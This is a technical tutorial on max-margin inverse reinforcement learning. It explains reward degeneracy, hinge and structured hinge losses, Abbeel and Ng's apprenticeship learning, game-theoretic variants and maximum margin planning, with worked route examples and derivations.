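# Structured hinge losses in max-margin inverse reinforcement learning

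## Rewards inferred from behaviour, and the hinge loss

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem is worth solving because people can often show good behaviour far more easily than they can write a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could confidently state how much weight each factor should get.

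Max-margin methods are one way to infer a reward from behaviour. They look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a clear amount, called the margin, and they express this requirement as a loss function to minimise. This loss is derived from the hinge loss, which researchers first used to train classifiers.

### Policies, visits and features

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R. In the inverse problem, the observer knows all of this except R. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Its value is the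 expected discounted sum of rewards from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Most max-margin methods assume that the reward is linear in known features: R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a list of numbers describing what happens when the agent takes action a in state s, and w is a list of weights. The designer picks the features, and only the weights are unknown. This assumption makes the value of a policy very simple. Write ρ(s,a) for the visit frequency of a state and action, meaning the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting γ^t. Adding up the rewards by state and action, instead of in order of time, gives the same total:

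value of y = Σ ρ(s,a) R(s,a) = Σ ρ(s,a) w·φ(s,a) = w · Σ ρ(s,a) φ(s,a) = w·f(y)

The vector f(y) holds the feature expectations of the policy y. Abbeel and Ng reach the same formula by taking w outside the expectation. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every w, even if their actions differ. If the environment is deterministic and the policy follows a single path, f(y) is the (discounted) sum of the features along that path.

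For example, a courier can reach an address by three routes, and rewards are not discounted. The first feature is 1 if the road is smooth, and the second is 1 if the road avoids a cliff edge. The expert takes route E, which is smooth and safe, with features (1,1). Route B is bumpy but safe, with features (0,1), and route D is smooth but dangerous, with features (1,0). Under weights w = (w₁, w₂), E scores w₁ + w₂, B scores w₂ and D scores w₁, so E leads B by w₁ and D by w₂. Route E is therefore strictly the best if and only if both weights are positive.

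That leaves a quadrant of rewards that fit the demonstration perfectly, including the weights (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100). As long as E is open, a courier takes the same route under either. If roadworks close E, a courier who follows the first reward drives along the cliff, and one who follows the second takes the bumpy road. The demonstration alone gives no reason to prefer either reward.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

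The courier's case is typical. For any observed policy, a large set of rewards makes that policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The zero reward, w = 0, is always in this set because it gives every policy value zero, so all policies are optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that constant rewards are also in the set when the process never ends. If every state gives reward c, every policy has value c/(1−γ).

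Rewards that do carry information about the expert come in large families as well. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number and leaves the order of the policies alone. Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ on states, the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a path that starts at s₀, the additions sum to

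γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). (In a task that ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero.) Every policy from a given starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that scaling and shaping are also the only changes safe in general: any other change can make the optimal policy suboptimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

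An observer who works with one known environment knows more about it, but the reward becomes more ambiguous, because changes to the reward that would alter optimal behaviour in other environments may not alter it in this one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what an optimal policy leaves undetermined. For any function Ψ on states, used as the value function, a new reward preserves the optimal actions if, for each of them, the expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ of the present state, while for every other action the sum is smaller by any amount. Optimal behaviour therefore determines which actions are worse but not how much worse, and a margin concerns the size of that difference.

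The theorem assumes an expert who takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so such an expert would fit it only by choosing at random among all actions. Max-margin methods usually require only that the demonstrated behaviour be among the best, which allows the zero reward.

An expert who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about the reward. If the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, at a known rate, we can infer from the frequency of each mistake how much value it loses. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case the behaviour determines the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for continuous states and actions, except that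 the reward is also undetermined for events that the expert's behaviour never produces. Max-margin methods assume no such model of mistakes, so they cannot use these results and need another source for the missing information.

Fixed features remove part of the ambiguity, since a shaped reward is usually no longer a weighted sum of the original features. In the courier's case, the two leads are the two weights, so any change to w changes a lead, which rules out shaping entirely. The size of the leads is still undetermined.

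### Ng and Russell's linear programs

Ng and Russell first described the whole set of rewards that fit a policy and then proposed a rule for picking one. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, the observer knows the expert's action in every state, and the actions are numbered so that the expert always takes action 1. Let R be the vector of rewards, one entry per state, and let P be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action 1. The values V of the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. Each row of the inverse lists the discounted visits to every state from one starting state, so this is the visit-frequency formula again.

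The policy is optimal exactly when no single switch to another action, in any state, would improve matters. Since the present state pays the same whichever action the agent takes, only the value of the next state counts, and the condition becomes

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where P_a is the matrix of next-state probabilities under a and the inequality holds in each state separately. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it is linear in R. It is also remarkably economical. A 16 × 16 grid with five actions has 5²⁵⁶ deterministic policies, roughly 10¹⁷⁹, and the condition compares the expert's policy with all of them by means of 256 × 4 = 1,024 inequalities.

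Each inequality confines R to one side of a plane through the origin, so the rewards that fit form a cone with its tip at zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify problems by the shape of this cone. At one extreme, infinitely many directions fit, and some of them make the expert's policy strictly the best. At the other, they write, no non-zero reward fits. This overlooks constant rewards, which satisfy every inequality with equality and are the only rewards that fit in that case. This case occurs, for example, when an agent stays put in each of two states although it could always move to the other. Staying in the first state is optimal only if its reward is at least as large as the second's, and staying in the second only if the reverse holds, so the two rewards must be equal.

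To choose within the cone, Ng and Russell proposed two criteria. The first is to maximise the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action, added up over the states. The gap grows in proportion to R, so the program needs a ceiling R_max on the size of each reward, and the ceiling does nothing except set the scale. The second criterion is a penalty on size: λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. A penalty of this form tends to push entries to exactly zero, which leaves a simple reward concentrated on a few states. Together they give the problem

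maximise Σ_s min over a ≠ 1 of [(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R]_s − λ Σ_s |R_s|

subject to the optimality condition and to |R_s| ≤ R_max. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, and its optimal policy agreed with the original in 94% of states. The other 6% are presumably ties, because the constraints guarantee that the original policy is still optimal under the recovered reward. This is a good result, but it was obtained under favourable conditions, with a single small environment and an expert who never errs and whose choice is recorded in every state.

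Neither criterion depends on the expert's aims, though. On the courier's routes, the gap between E and the next-best route is the smaller of w₁ and w₂. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns (1,1) for small λ and (0,0) for λ above one half. Weights of (1,1) make a bumpy road and a cliff edge equally bad. Nothing in the demonstration supports this equality, which arises because the rule uses only the gap to the next-best route, regardless of what kind of route that is.

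In most applications the observer has some recorded paths but not the full policy, so the state-by-state condition cannot be applied. Ng and Russell gave another algorithm for this case, which Jordan Alexander describes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). It estimates the expert's value from the recorded paths, compares it with the values of a list of candidate policies, and chooses the feature weights that favour the expert most. It then finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The algorithm compares whole policies, w·f_E against w·f(y), and the number of possible alternatives is again enormous.

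### The hinge loss, from two labels to many paths

Hard constraints can also fail when demonstrations conflict, because there may be no informative reward that satisfies every constraint. A loss function instead penalises each violation, so the optimiser can trade one off against another.

The hinge loss comes from binary classification. A classifier gives each example a score g, and the sign of the score is its guess at the label, which is +1 or −1. Counting wrong guesses would be the obvious loss, but the count is a step function: flat almost everywhere, with no slope to show an optimiser which way to go. The hinge loss replaces it with

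max(0, 1 − label × g)

For an example with label +1, a score of 2 gives a hinge loss of 0, a score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7 even though the guess is right, and a score of −0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. *The Lovász Hinge* (2015) presents the hinge as one of several convex functions that bound the step from above. Every wrong guess has a loss of at least 1, so a low total hinge loss guarantees few mistakes. Because the hinge is convex, an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Support vector machines, the classifiers that made the hinge famous, minimise the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the squared length of w.

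A choice between two routes has the same form. Let the score be the expert's lead, w·f_E − w·f(y). Against route B alone, the loss is max(0, 1 − w₁), which reaches zero once E leads by a full unit. Because this margin is fixed at 1, rescaling w can now change the loss, and halving w can cause a violation. The fixed margin also gives the zero reward a loss of 1, even though that reward satisfies the bare optimality condition. With the penalty on w included, the zero reward may still minimise the overall objective.

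With more alternatives, we can add one such comparison for each, but paths soon become too numerous for this. Twenty steps with five actions each already allow about 95 trillion sequences. The neighbouring field of inverse optimization had the same difficulty, as *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes in a review. Early work there, which included estimating the costs of road links from observed shortest paths, compared the observed decision with every feasible one, and was therefore limited to problems with finitely many feasible decisions. Machine learning also faced very large numbers of alternatives when predicting structured outputs such as sentences, parse trees and sequences of labels. *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, 2003) trained a model to read handwritten words that averaged about eight letters. With an alphabet of 26 letters, there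 are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, and the correct one has to outscore all the others.

Structured outputs also differ in how wrong they are. In *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) point out that a parse tree with one misplaced node should be treated differently from one that is wrong throughout, whereas a plain count of wrong outputs treats them alike. Taskar and colleagues made the required margin proportional to the number of wrong letters, so a string with six errors must score below the correct word by six times as much as a string with one. More generally, the designer chooses a task loss L(y) that measures how far an output y departs from the demonstration, with L equal to zero for the demonstration itself. The structured hinge loss combines L with the score and penalizes the worst violation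 among all the alternatives, so searching for that one alternative can replace listing them all.

In the courier example, suppose the designer sets L(B) = 1 and L(D) = 4 because they judge driving along the cliff to be a more serious departure from the expert's route than a rough ride.

| Route | Features f(y) | Score w·f(y) | Lead of E over the route | Task loss L(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (expert) | (1,1) | w₁ + w₂ | – | 0 |
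| B (bumpy) | (0,1) | w₂ | w₁ | 1 |
| D (dangerous) | (1,0) | w₁ | w₂ | 4 |

The first four columns follow from the features and the weights. The last column is the designer's judgement, and more trips along route E could not confirm or correct it.

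## Apprenticeship learning by separating feature expectations

Before task losses were used for this problem, Abbeel and Ng developed an algorithm that required the same margin over every alternative. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded paths, it keeps a list of policies and adds one per round. Abbeel and Ng called their goal apprenticeship learning. They wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, which is a more modest aim than recovering that reward.

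### Why matching features is enough

Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights w* add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Suppose also that we have a policy y whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then

|w*·f(y) − w*·f_E| = |w*·(f(y) − f_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖f(y) − f_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because a dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine is never more than 1. The second needs ‖w*‖ ≤ 1. If we square the sum of the absolute weights, we get the sum of their squares plus cross terms that are never negative, so the length of w* is at most that sum, which is at most 1.

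The proof depends on w* only through its size, so the policy y is within ε of the expert under every admissible linear reward, and we don't need to identify the true one. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the policy loses an additional amount proportional to the worst approximation error.

For the same reason, the guarantee covers the policy but not the reward. A policy that does well under every admissible reward gives no evidence for any particular one. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

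### The algorithm

1. Estimate f_E by averaging the discounted feature sums of the expert's recorded paths.
2. Pick any policy y₀, compute f(y₀), and start a list with it.
3. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one that gives the expert the largest margin t over the list: t = max over w of min over j of w·(f_E − f(y_j)).
4. If t ≤ ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and go back to step 3.

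Step 3 chooses a candidate reward, with weights w, under which the expert beats every listed policy by at least t. Step 5 searches for a policy that does well enough under that reward to break this margin. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as minimising the margin, which is fair even though step 3 maximises it over the current list, because each new policy tends to reduce it. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) modifies the loop to work when step 5 returns policies that are only close to optimal.

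Step 3 is the training problem of a support vector machine in which f_E has the label +1 and every listed f(y_j) has the label −1. Training finds the plane that separates the two classes with the widest empty band around it. The weight vector w is the unit vector perpendicular to that plane, and t is the width of the band. Support vector machines usually fix the margin at 1 and minimize the length of w, while step 3 limits the length of w and maximizes the margin. Dividing w by t converts the step 3 form into the usual one and gives a vector of length 1/t. This length grows without limit as t approaches 0, and at t = 0 no weights achieve a margin of 1.

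The margin t is also the distance from f_E to the nearest point of the list's convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of its feature expectations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For any point x in the hull, the unit vector that favours the expert most points from x towards f_E and gives a lead of ‖f_E − x‖. The minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum in step 3, so t is the smallest of these leads. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) applies the same argument to the set of all policies. The policy with the best worst-case value relative to the expert is the one whose feature expectations are nearest to the expert's.

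When the loop stops, every weight vector of length at most 1 has some policy on the list that scores within ε of the expert. Which policy that is depends on the weights, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the agent can draw one policy at random before its first step and follow it to the end. The nearest point of the hull is a weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations, and its coefficients serve as the probabilities for the draw. The mixture's feature expectations equal the nearest point, so the inequality above applies to it. With k features, the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

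The guarantee for a mixture applies to its average performance, so a single run may follow a poor policy from start to finish. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to replace any mixture with one ordinary policy of equal value. The method averages the component policies' visit frequencies, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The new policy then chooses each action in proportion to its averaged frequency in the current state.

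### The projection version and its speed

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that needs no support vector machine. It keeps a single point f̄, which starts at f(y₀). Each round finds an optimal policy for the reward weights w = f_E − f̄, then moves f̄ to the point nearest f_E on the line through f̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. The distance from f̄ to f_E takes the place of t.

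A short calculation bounds the number of rounds. Let d be the distance before a move, and let D = √k/(1−γ), which is the greatest possible distance between two vectors of feature expectations. If the expert's feature expectations are attainable, the planner's policy scores at least as high as the expert under w, so the line from f̄ to the new point cannot turn too far away from f_E. Working out the angle gives

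new squared distance ≤ d²(1 − d²/D²)

and therefore 1/d² rises by at least 1/D² in every round. After n rounds, d is at most D/√n, so k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds are enough to reach ε. The original max-margin version moves to the nearest point of the whole hull, which is at least as close, so the bound covers it too.

The theorem in Abbeel and Ng has an additional factor of log(k/((1−γ)ε)). Zahavy and colleagues removed it by recognising the projection version as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure that minimises a convex function over a set by solving a series of linear problems, which here are planning problems. They then added steps that reduce the probability of policies from earlier rounds that now worsen the match. With these steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). However, the rate depends on the shape of the set of attainable feature expectations, and Zahavy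 and colleagues leave open how to bound this dependence from the decision process. The modified method also converged faster in their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator.

### What happens to the last reward

In the courier's case, the expert's route E has features (1,1), the bumpy route B has (0,1) and the dangerous route D has (1,0). Let the list start with B. The expert's advantage over B is (1,0), so the best weights are (1,0), which reward smoothness and give no weight to the cliff. Routes D and E now tie for best. Suppose the planner returns D.

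| Round | List | Weights w | Margin t | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | 1 | D (tied with E) |
| 2 | B, D | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | E |
| 3 | B, D, E | any with w₁, w₂ ≥ 0 and length at most 1, including (0, 0) | 0 | – |

In the second round, the weights have to favour E over both other routes, and equal weights do this best. The margin of 0.71 is the distance from (1,1) to (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between B and D. The planner then returns E, the expert's own route, so in the third round no weights give a positive margin, and the zero reward is as good a solution as any other. The algorithm has found the right policy, but its final reward may not distinguish between routes.

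It can even be misleading. If the planner breaks the first tie in favour of E, the list holds only B and E, and the loop stops one round earlier. The only remaining condition on w is then w₁ ≥ 0. Weights of (0, −1) satisfy it, and they make the cliff road the best of the three.

The same collapse happens whenever f_E lies in the convex hull of the list. Write f_E as an average of the listed f(y_j) with probabilities p_j. For any w, the average of the expert's leads is

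Σ p_j w·(f_E − f(y_j)) = w·f_E − w·Σ p_j f(y_j) = 0

If the average lead is zero, the smallest lead cannot be positive. The zero reward makes every lead zero, so w = 0 with t = 0 is a solution. A non-zero w also achieves t = 0 only if it gives every policy in the average the same score as the expert. In the projection version, w is the remaining mismatch f_E − f̄, so it shrinks to zero as the match improves.

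With a positive ε, the max-margin version usually stops slightly earlier, while t is still above zero and w still has length 1. This w points towards the remaining mismatch, much of which may be sampling error if f_E is estimated from a few recorded paths.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) connects the trivial solution with imperfect experts, because there may be no reward under which a suboptimal expert outperforms all other policies. The program can return w = 0 and t = 0 in that case, but it also does so for the courier on route E, who is optimal under every pair of positive weights. A successful match produces this solution, whatever the quality of the expert.

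The expert's quality affects how many other solutions remain. As Zahavy and colleagues note, an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary of the set of attainable feature expectations. Under at least one non-zero reward, this expert does at least as well as every policy, so that reward remains a solution until the algorithm ends. No such reward exists for an expert in the interior. For example, a second courier who chooses E on half of all trips, B on a quarter and D on a quarter has f_E = (0.75, 0.75). Starting from B, the algorithm finds the weights (0.95, −0.32) and the planner returns D. The next weights are (0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 0.35, and the planner returns E. The expert now lies inside the triangle formed by the three routes, so w = 0 is the only solution left.

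The weights from one round earlier were sensible, and they produced a route that is better than this expert's habits under any positive weights. Keeping only the last reward would therefore be a mistake, but Gammelli and colleagues' algorithm returns the final round's weights together with the best-matching policy. Keeping each policy with the weights that generated it avoids this problem, and Abbeel and Ng report their weights this way.

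### Experiments on a grid and a highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the attempt failed and it moved at random. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, each with one feature that showed whether the agent was in it. Each region had a 10% chance of getting a random positive reward and otherwise had none. The expert followed the optimal policy.

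When f_E was known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. The plotted distances, averaged over 40 runs of up to 30 rounds, are at most 0.04 after rescaling by 1 − γ. The worst-case bound for reaching 0.04 with 64 features is 64/0.04², or 40,000 rounds, so it is very pessimistic for this problem.

They then varied the number of recorded expert paths and compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule per region, either to choose actions as often as the expert did there or to always take the expert's most common action. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance with a few paths, far fewer than the others needed, and fewer still when it knew in advance which regions carried rewards.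 The two methods with one rule per region never reached the expert's level, because a single rule per region cannot express the expert's policy.

The comparison favours the algorithm in two respects. First, its score is the value of the best policy on its list, which the experimenters could identify because they knew the true reward. A user without that knowledge would have to inspect the policies and choose one, or use the mixture. Second, the algorithm plans with a full model of the grid, while the simpler methods do no planning. It therefore needs fewer demonstrations partly because it has the model, though Abbeel and Ng credit the compact description of the reward.

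In the second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, with 15 features for lanes and distances, and the authors selected a policy by inspection. Each selected policy recognisably reproduced its style, though sometimes only roughly. In the car-hitting style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

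No true reward existed here, so the weights can only be checked for plausibility. Collisions received a weight of −0.077 in the careful style and +0.234 in the car-hitting style, which makes sense. The careful driver also preferred the middle lane to the left lane, yet the two lanes received almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The learned policy still used the middle lane more than twice as often as the left, so a policy can evidently reproduce a preference that is barely visible in its weights.

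### Using what the designer knows about the features

Matching an expert means matching the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every feature, so that more of each feature is never worse. The weights are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. The problem becomes a zero-sum game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert:

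v* = max over y of min over w of w·(f(y) − f_E)

The value v* is never negative, since the apprentice can always match the expert. It is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature, and that policy is better whatever the true weights are. For the courier who varies the route, always taking E scores 0.25 higher than the courier on both features, so this is the solution and v* = 0.25. Exact feature matching would take the cliff road on a quarter of trips, as the courier does.

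To solve the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it plans a policy for the current weights and compares that policy with the expert, feature by feature. It then reduces the weights of features on which the apprentice is ahead relative to those on which it is behind, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. After the last round, it returns an equal mixture of the policies from every round. The number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k, and no round needs a quadratic program.

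Syed and Schapire compared their game-based method with the projection version in a driving simulator, where the features marked speed as good and collisions and driving off the road as bad. When the expert drove fast and ignored other cars, both the expert and the projection version had 1.1 collisions per second, while their method had 0.5 at the same speed. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection version copied all of this, while their method drove at medium speed, had no collisions, and never left the road.

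Syed and Schapire also ran the method with no expert, by setting f_E to zero, and reported the same behaviour as with the bad expert. The improvement with the bad expert therefore came from the designer's choice of signs, with no visible contribution from the demonstration. If the designer is unsure of a sign, they advise including both the feature and its negative. When every feature has its negative, exceeding the expert on one means falling short by the same amount on the other, so v* is zero and the method goes back to imitation.

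The weights in this game are no better as an estimate of the expert's reward. They show where the apprentice is still behind. Syed and colleagues later dropped the weights from the computation and wrote the game as one linear program over visit frequencies. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds to find a policy with 95% of the expert's value, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest version of the game-playing algorithm. But it did worse than the game-playing algorithm when the expert was poor. When the demonstrator cared only about speed and the experimenters drew the true weights at random, the linear program's policies averaged 8.84, compared with 9.83 for the game-playing algorithm and 8.25 for the expert.

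### The reward as a classifier

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives another reading of the algorithm in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He treats the support vector machine as a classifier trained to distinguish the expert from every policy on the list, and the planner as a learner trained to be indistinguishable from the expert. The "reward" is then the classifier's score, and Christiano considers both names reasonable. On this reading, the collapse is expected, because the classifier cannot distinguish the learner from the expert once their behaviour matches on every feature. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he suggests trying neural networks in place of the support vector machine.

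The reading also explains why the algorithm keeps its whole list. A classifier trained only against the latest policy could choose the weights (1,0) against B, making D optimal, and then (0,1) against D, making B optimal. With ties broken this way, the courier would alternate between the two bad routes for ever.

Christiano adds that the framework can never outperform the expert. This is true of a policy that exactly matches the expert's feature expectations, but the list may contain a better policy, as it does for the courier who varies the route. A designer who inspects the policies could choose E.

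His main worry is that the learner may be unable to match the expert. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human, and a learner that then pursues stars may score very few points, even if it could play for points as well as the human. In geometric terms, f_E lies outside the set of attainable feature expectations, t never falls below the distance to that set, and w points towards the feature the learner cannot attain.

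Mixing gives some protection, but how much depends on the units of the features. Suppose the human scores 0.8 points and collects 10 stars, and the learner can either score 0.8 points with no stars or collect 1 star with no points. The learner matches the human most closely by always collecting the star. If we count stars in tens, so that the human has 1 and the learner can get 0.1, the closest mixture collects the star only 15% of the time and keeps 85% of the points. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng's method implicitly assumes the correct scaling of the features is known. Christiano's remedy is for the human to inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars, and demonstrate the game again.

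## Maximum margin planning and the loss-augmented planner

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces policies for the environment where the expert acted. An outdoor robot constantly crosses new ground, so a policy for one map is of little use. Its planner can find the lowest-cost path across any map once every cell has a cost, but it needs a rule for computing that cost from the sensor readings at the cell. Engineers often wrote such rules by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved well. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed learning the rule from example paths, using the structured hinge loss that Taskar and colleagues had applied to handwritten words. Since a cost is a negative reward, learning the rule is the same as learning a reward.

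### Many maps and one weight vector

The training data consist of n planning problems. Problem i has its own states, actions, transition probabilities and features φ_i(s,a), and a demonstration y_i, which can be a path or a complete policy. For a robot, the features might be the elevation, slope and vegetation at each map cell. All the problems share one weight vector w, so a demonstration on one map can affect behaviour on another.

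Additional maps can also allow comparisons that the first map does not. In the courier's case, weights of (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100) fit route E equally well. If roadworks close E on a second map and the expert takes the bumpy route B instead of the dangerous route D, then w₂ must be at least as large as w₁, which rules out (100, 0.01).

Each problem also has a task loss L_i, which must be additive over state-action pairs. The designer gives each pair a penalty l_i(s,a) ≥ 0, and L_i(y) is the sum of these penalties, weighted by how often y visits each pair. The simplest penalty map is 0 along the demonstrated path and 1 elsewhere, so L_i counts the cells off that path. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed map, on which a path close to the demonstration has only a small loss. When actions have random outcomes, the designer can instead penalise actions that differ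 from the expert's in states the expert reaches. The designer can also use prior knowledge by putting a high penalty on a place known to be bad, which forces a large margin over every path through it.

### From margin constraints to a quadratic program

The margin requirement is that, for every problem i and every alternative y,

w·f_i(y_i) ≥ w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)

This is not yet a usable criterion. If the demonstration leads every alternative by any positive amount, multiplying w by a large enough number makes the leads exceed any margin, so the size of w has to have a price. There may also be no w that meets every constraint, so each problem gets a slack ζ_i, the amount by which its demonstration may miss the margin:

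minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ζ_i

subject to w·f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w·f_i(y) + L_i(y) for every i and y

The 2006 paper's version also has a factor for each problem, which can correct for differences in path length, and allows squared slack.

There is still one constraint for every alternative, but all of them hold if the tightest one does, so we can replace the right-hand side with its maximum over y. Linear-programming duality then turns this maximum into a short list of linear inequalities.

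The features and the task loss both add up over state-action pairs, so the right-hand side is the value of policy y under the loss-augmented reward w·φ_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a). Now choose a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ w·φ_i(s,a) + l_i(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a

where the sum is over next states s′. If we follow any policy from a starting state and apply the inequality again at every step, we find that v at the starting state is at least the policy's augmented value. Every valid v therefore gives an upper bound on all policies at once. The optimal value function is itself a valid v, and its bound is exact. The demonstration thus meets its constraint exactly when some valid v satisfies

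w·f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ Σ p₀(s) v(s)

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states. Ratliff and colleagues make v an additional unknown for each problem, which gives one compact quadratic program in w, ζ and v. For a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, each training map contributes only 1,281 constraints and 256 values of v.

General-purpose software can solve this program if it is small enough, but solving it is at least as hard as planning by linear programming, and specialised planners are often much faster. Ratliff and colleagues report that their method often quickly solves path-planning problems too large for a generic solver even to represent.

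### The structured hinge objective

The specialised planners become useful once the slack is gone. Slack adds to the objective, so at the minimum each ζ_i is exactly as large as the worst violation requires. Substituting that value gives

J(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ H_i(w)

H_i(w) = max over y of [w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)] − w·f_i(y_i)

Here H_i is the structured hinge loss for problem i. If the planner could return the demonstration, H_i is never negative, because the demonstration is one of the alternatives and has zero task loss. Otherwise, H_i can fall below zero. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, give the example of a delivery driver who visits one customer twice when the model allows a single visit, and they suggest replacing negative values with zero. They derived the same loss independently of planning, as a relaxation of a rule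 for choosing a central point in the cone of rewards that fit the data, and they show that maximum margin planning is a special case.

**Convexity.** For a fixed alternative y, the expression w·f(y) + L(y) − w·f_E is a linear function of w plus a constant, and H is the largest of these expressions. Take a point w = θu + (1−θ)u′ between two weight vectors u and u′, and let y be the alternative that attains the maximum at w. The expression for y at w is the weighted average of its values at u and u′, and those values are at most H(u) and H(u′). Hence

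H(w) ≤ θH(u) + (1−θ)H(u′)

which is the definition of convexity. Averaging over problems preserves it, and the squared norm makes J strictly convex, so J has exactly one minimiser for any λ above zero. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, introduce the method as a way to obtain a unique solution to inverse reinforcement learning. The solution is indeed unique, but only for a given task loss and a given λ, both of which the designer chooses. Uniqueness is therefore no evidence that the solution is the expert's reward.

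**The upper bound.** Let ŷ be the path that the planner returns in normal use, when it plans with the reward w·φ and no task loss. Since ŷ is optimal for that reward, w·f(ŷ) ≥ w·f_E, and therefore

L(ŷ) ≤ L(ŷ) + w·f(ŷ) − w·f_E ≤ H(w)

The second inequality holds because ŷ is one of the alternatives in the maximum, so the task loss of the planned path never exceeds the hinge loss. The bound is useful because L(ŷ), like a binary classifier's error count, is a step function of w and therefore very hard to minimise directly.

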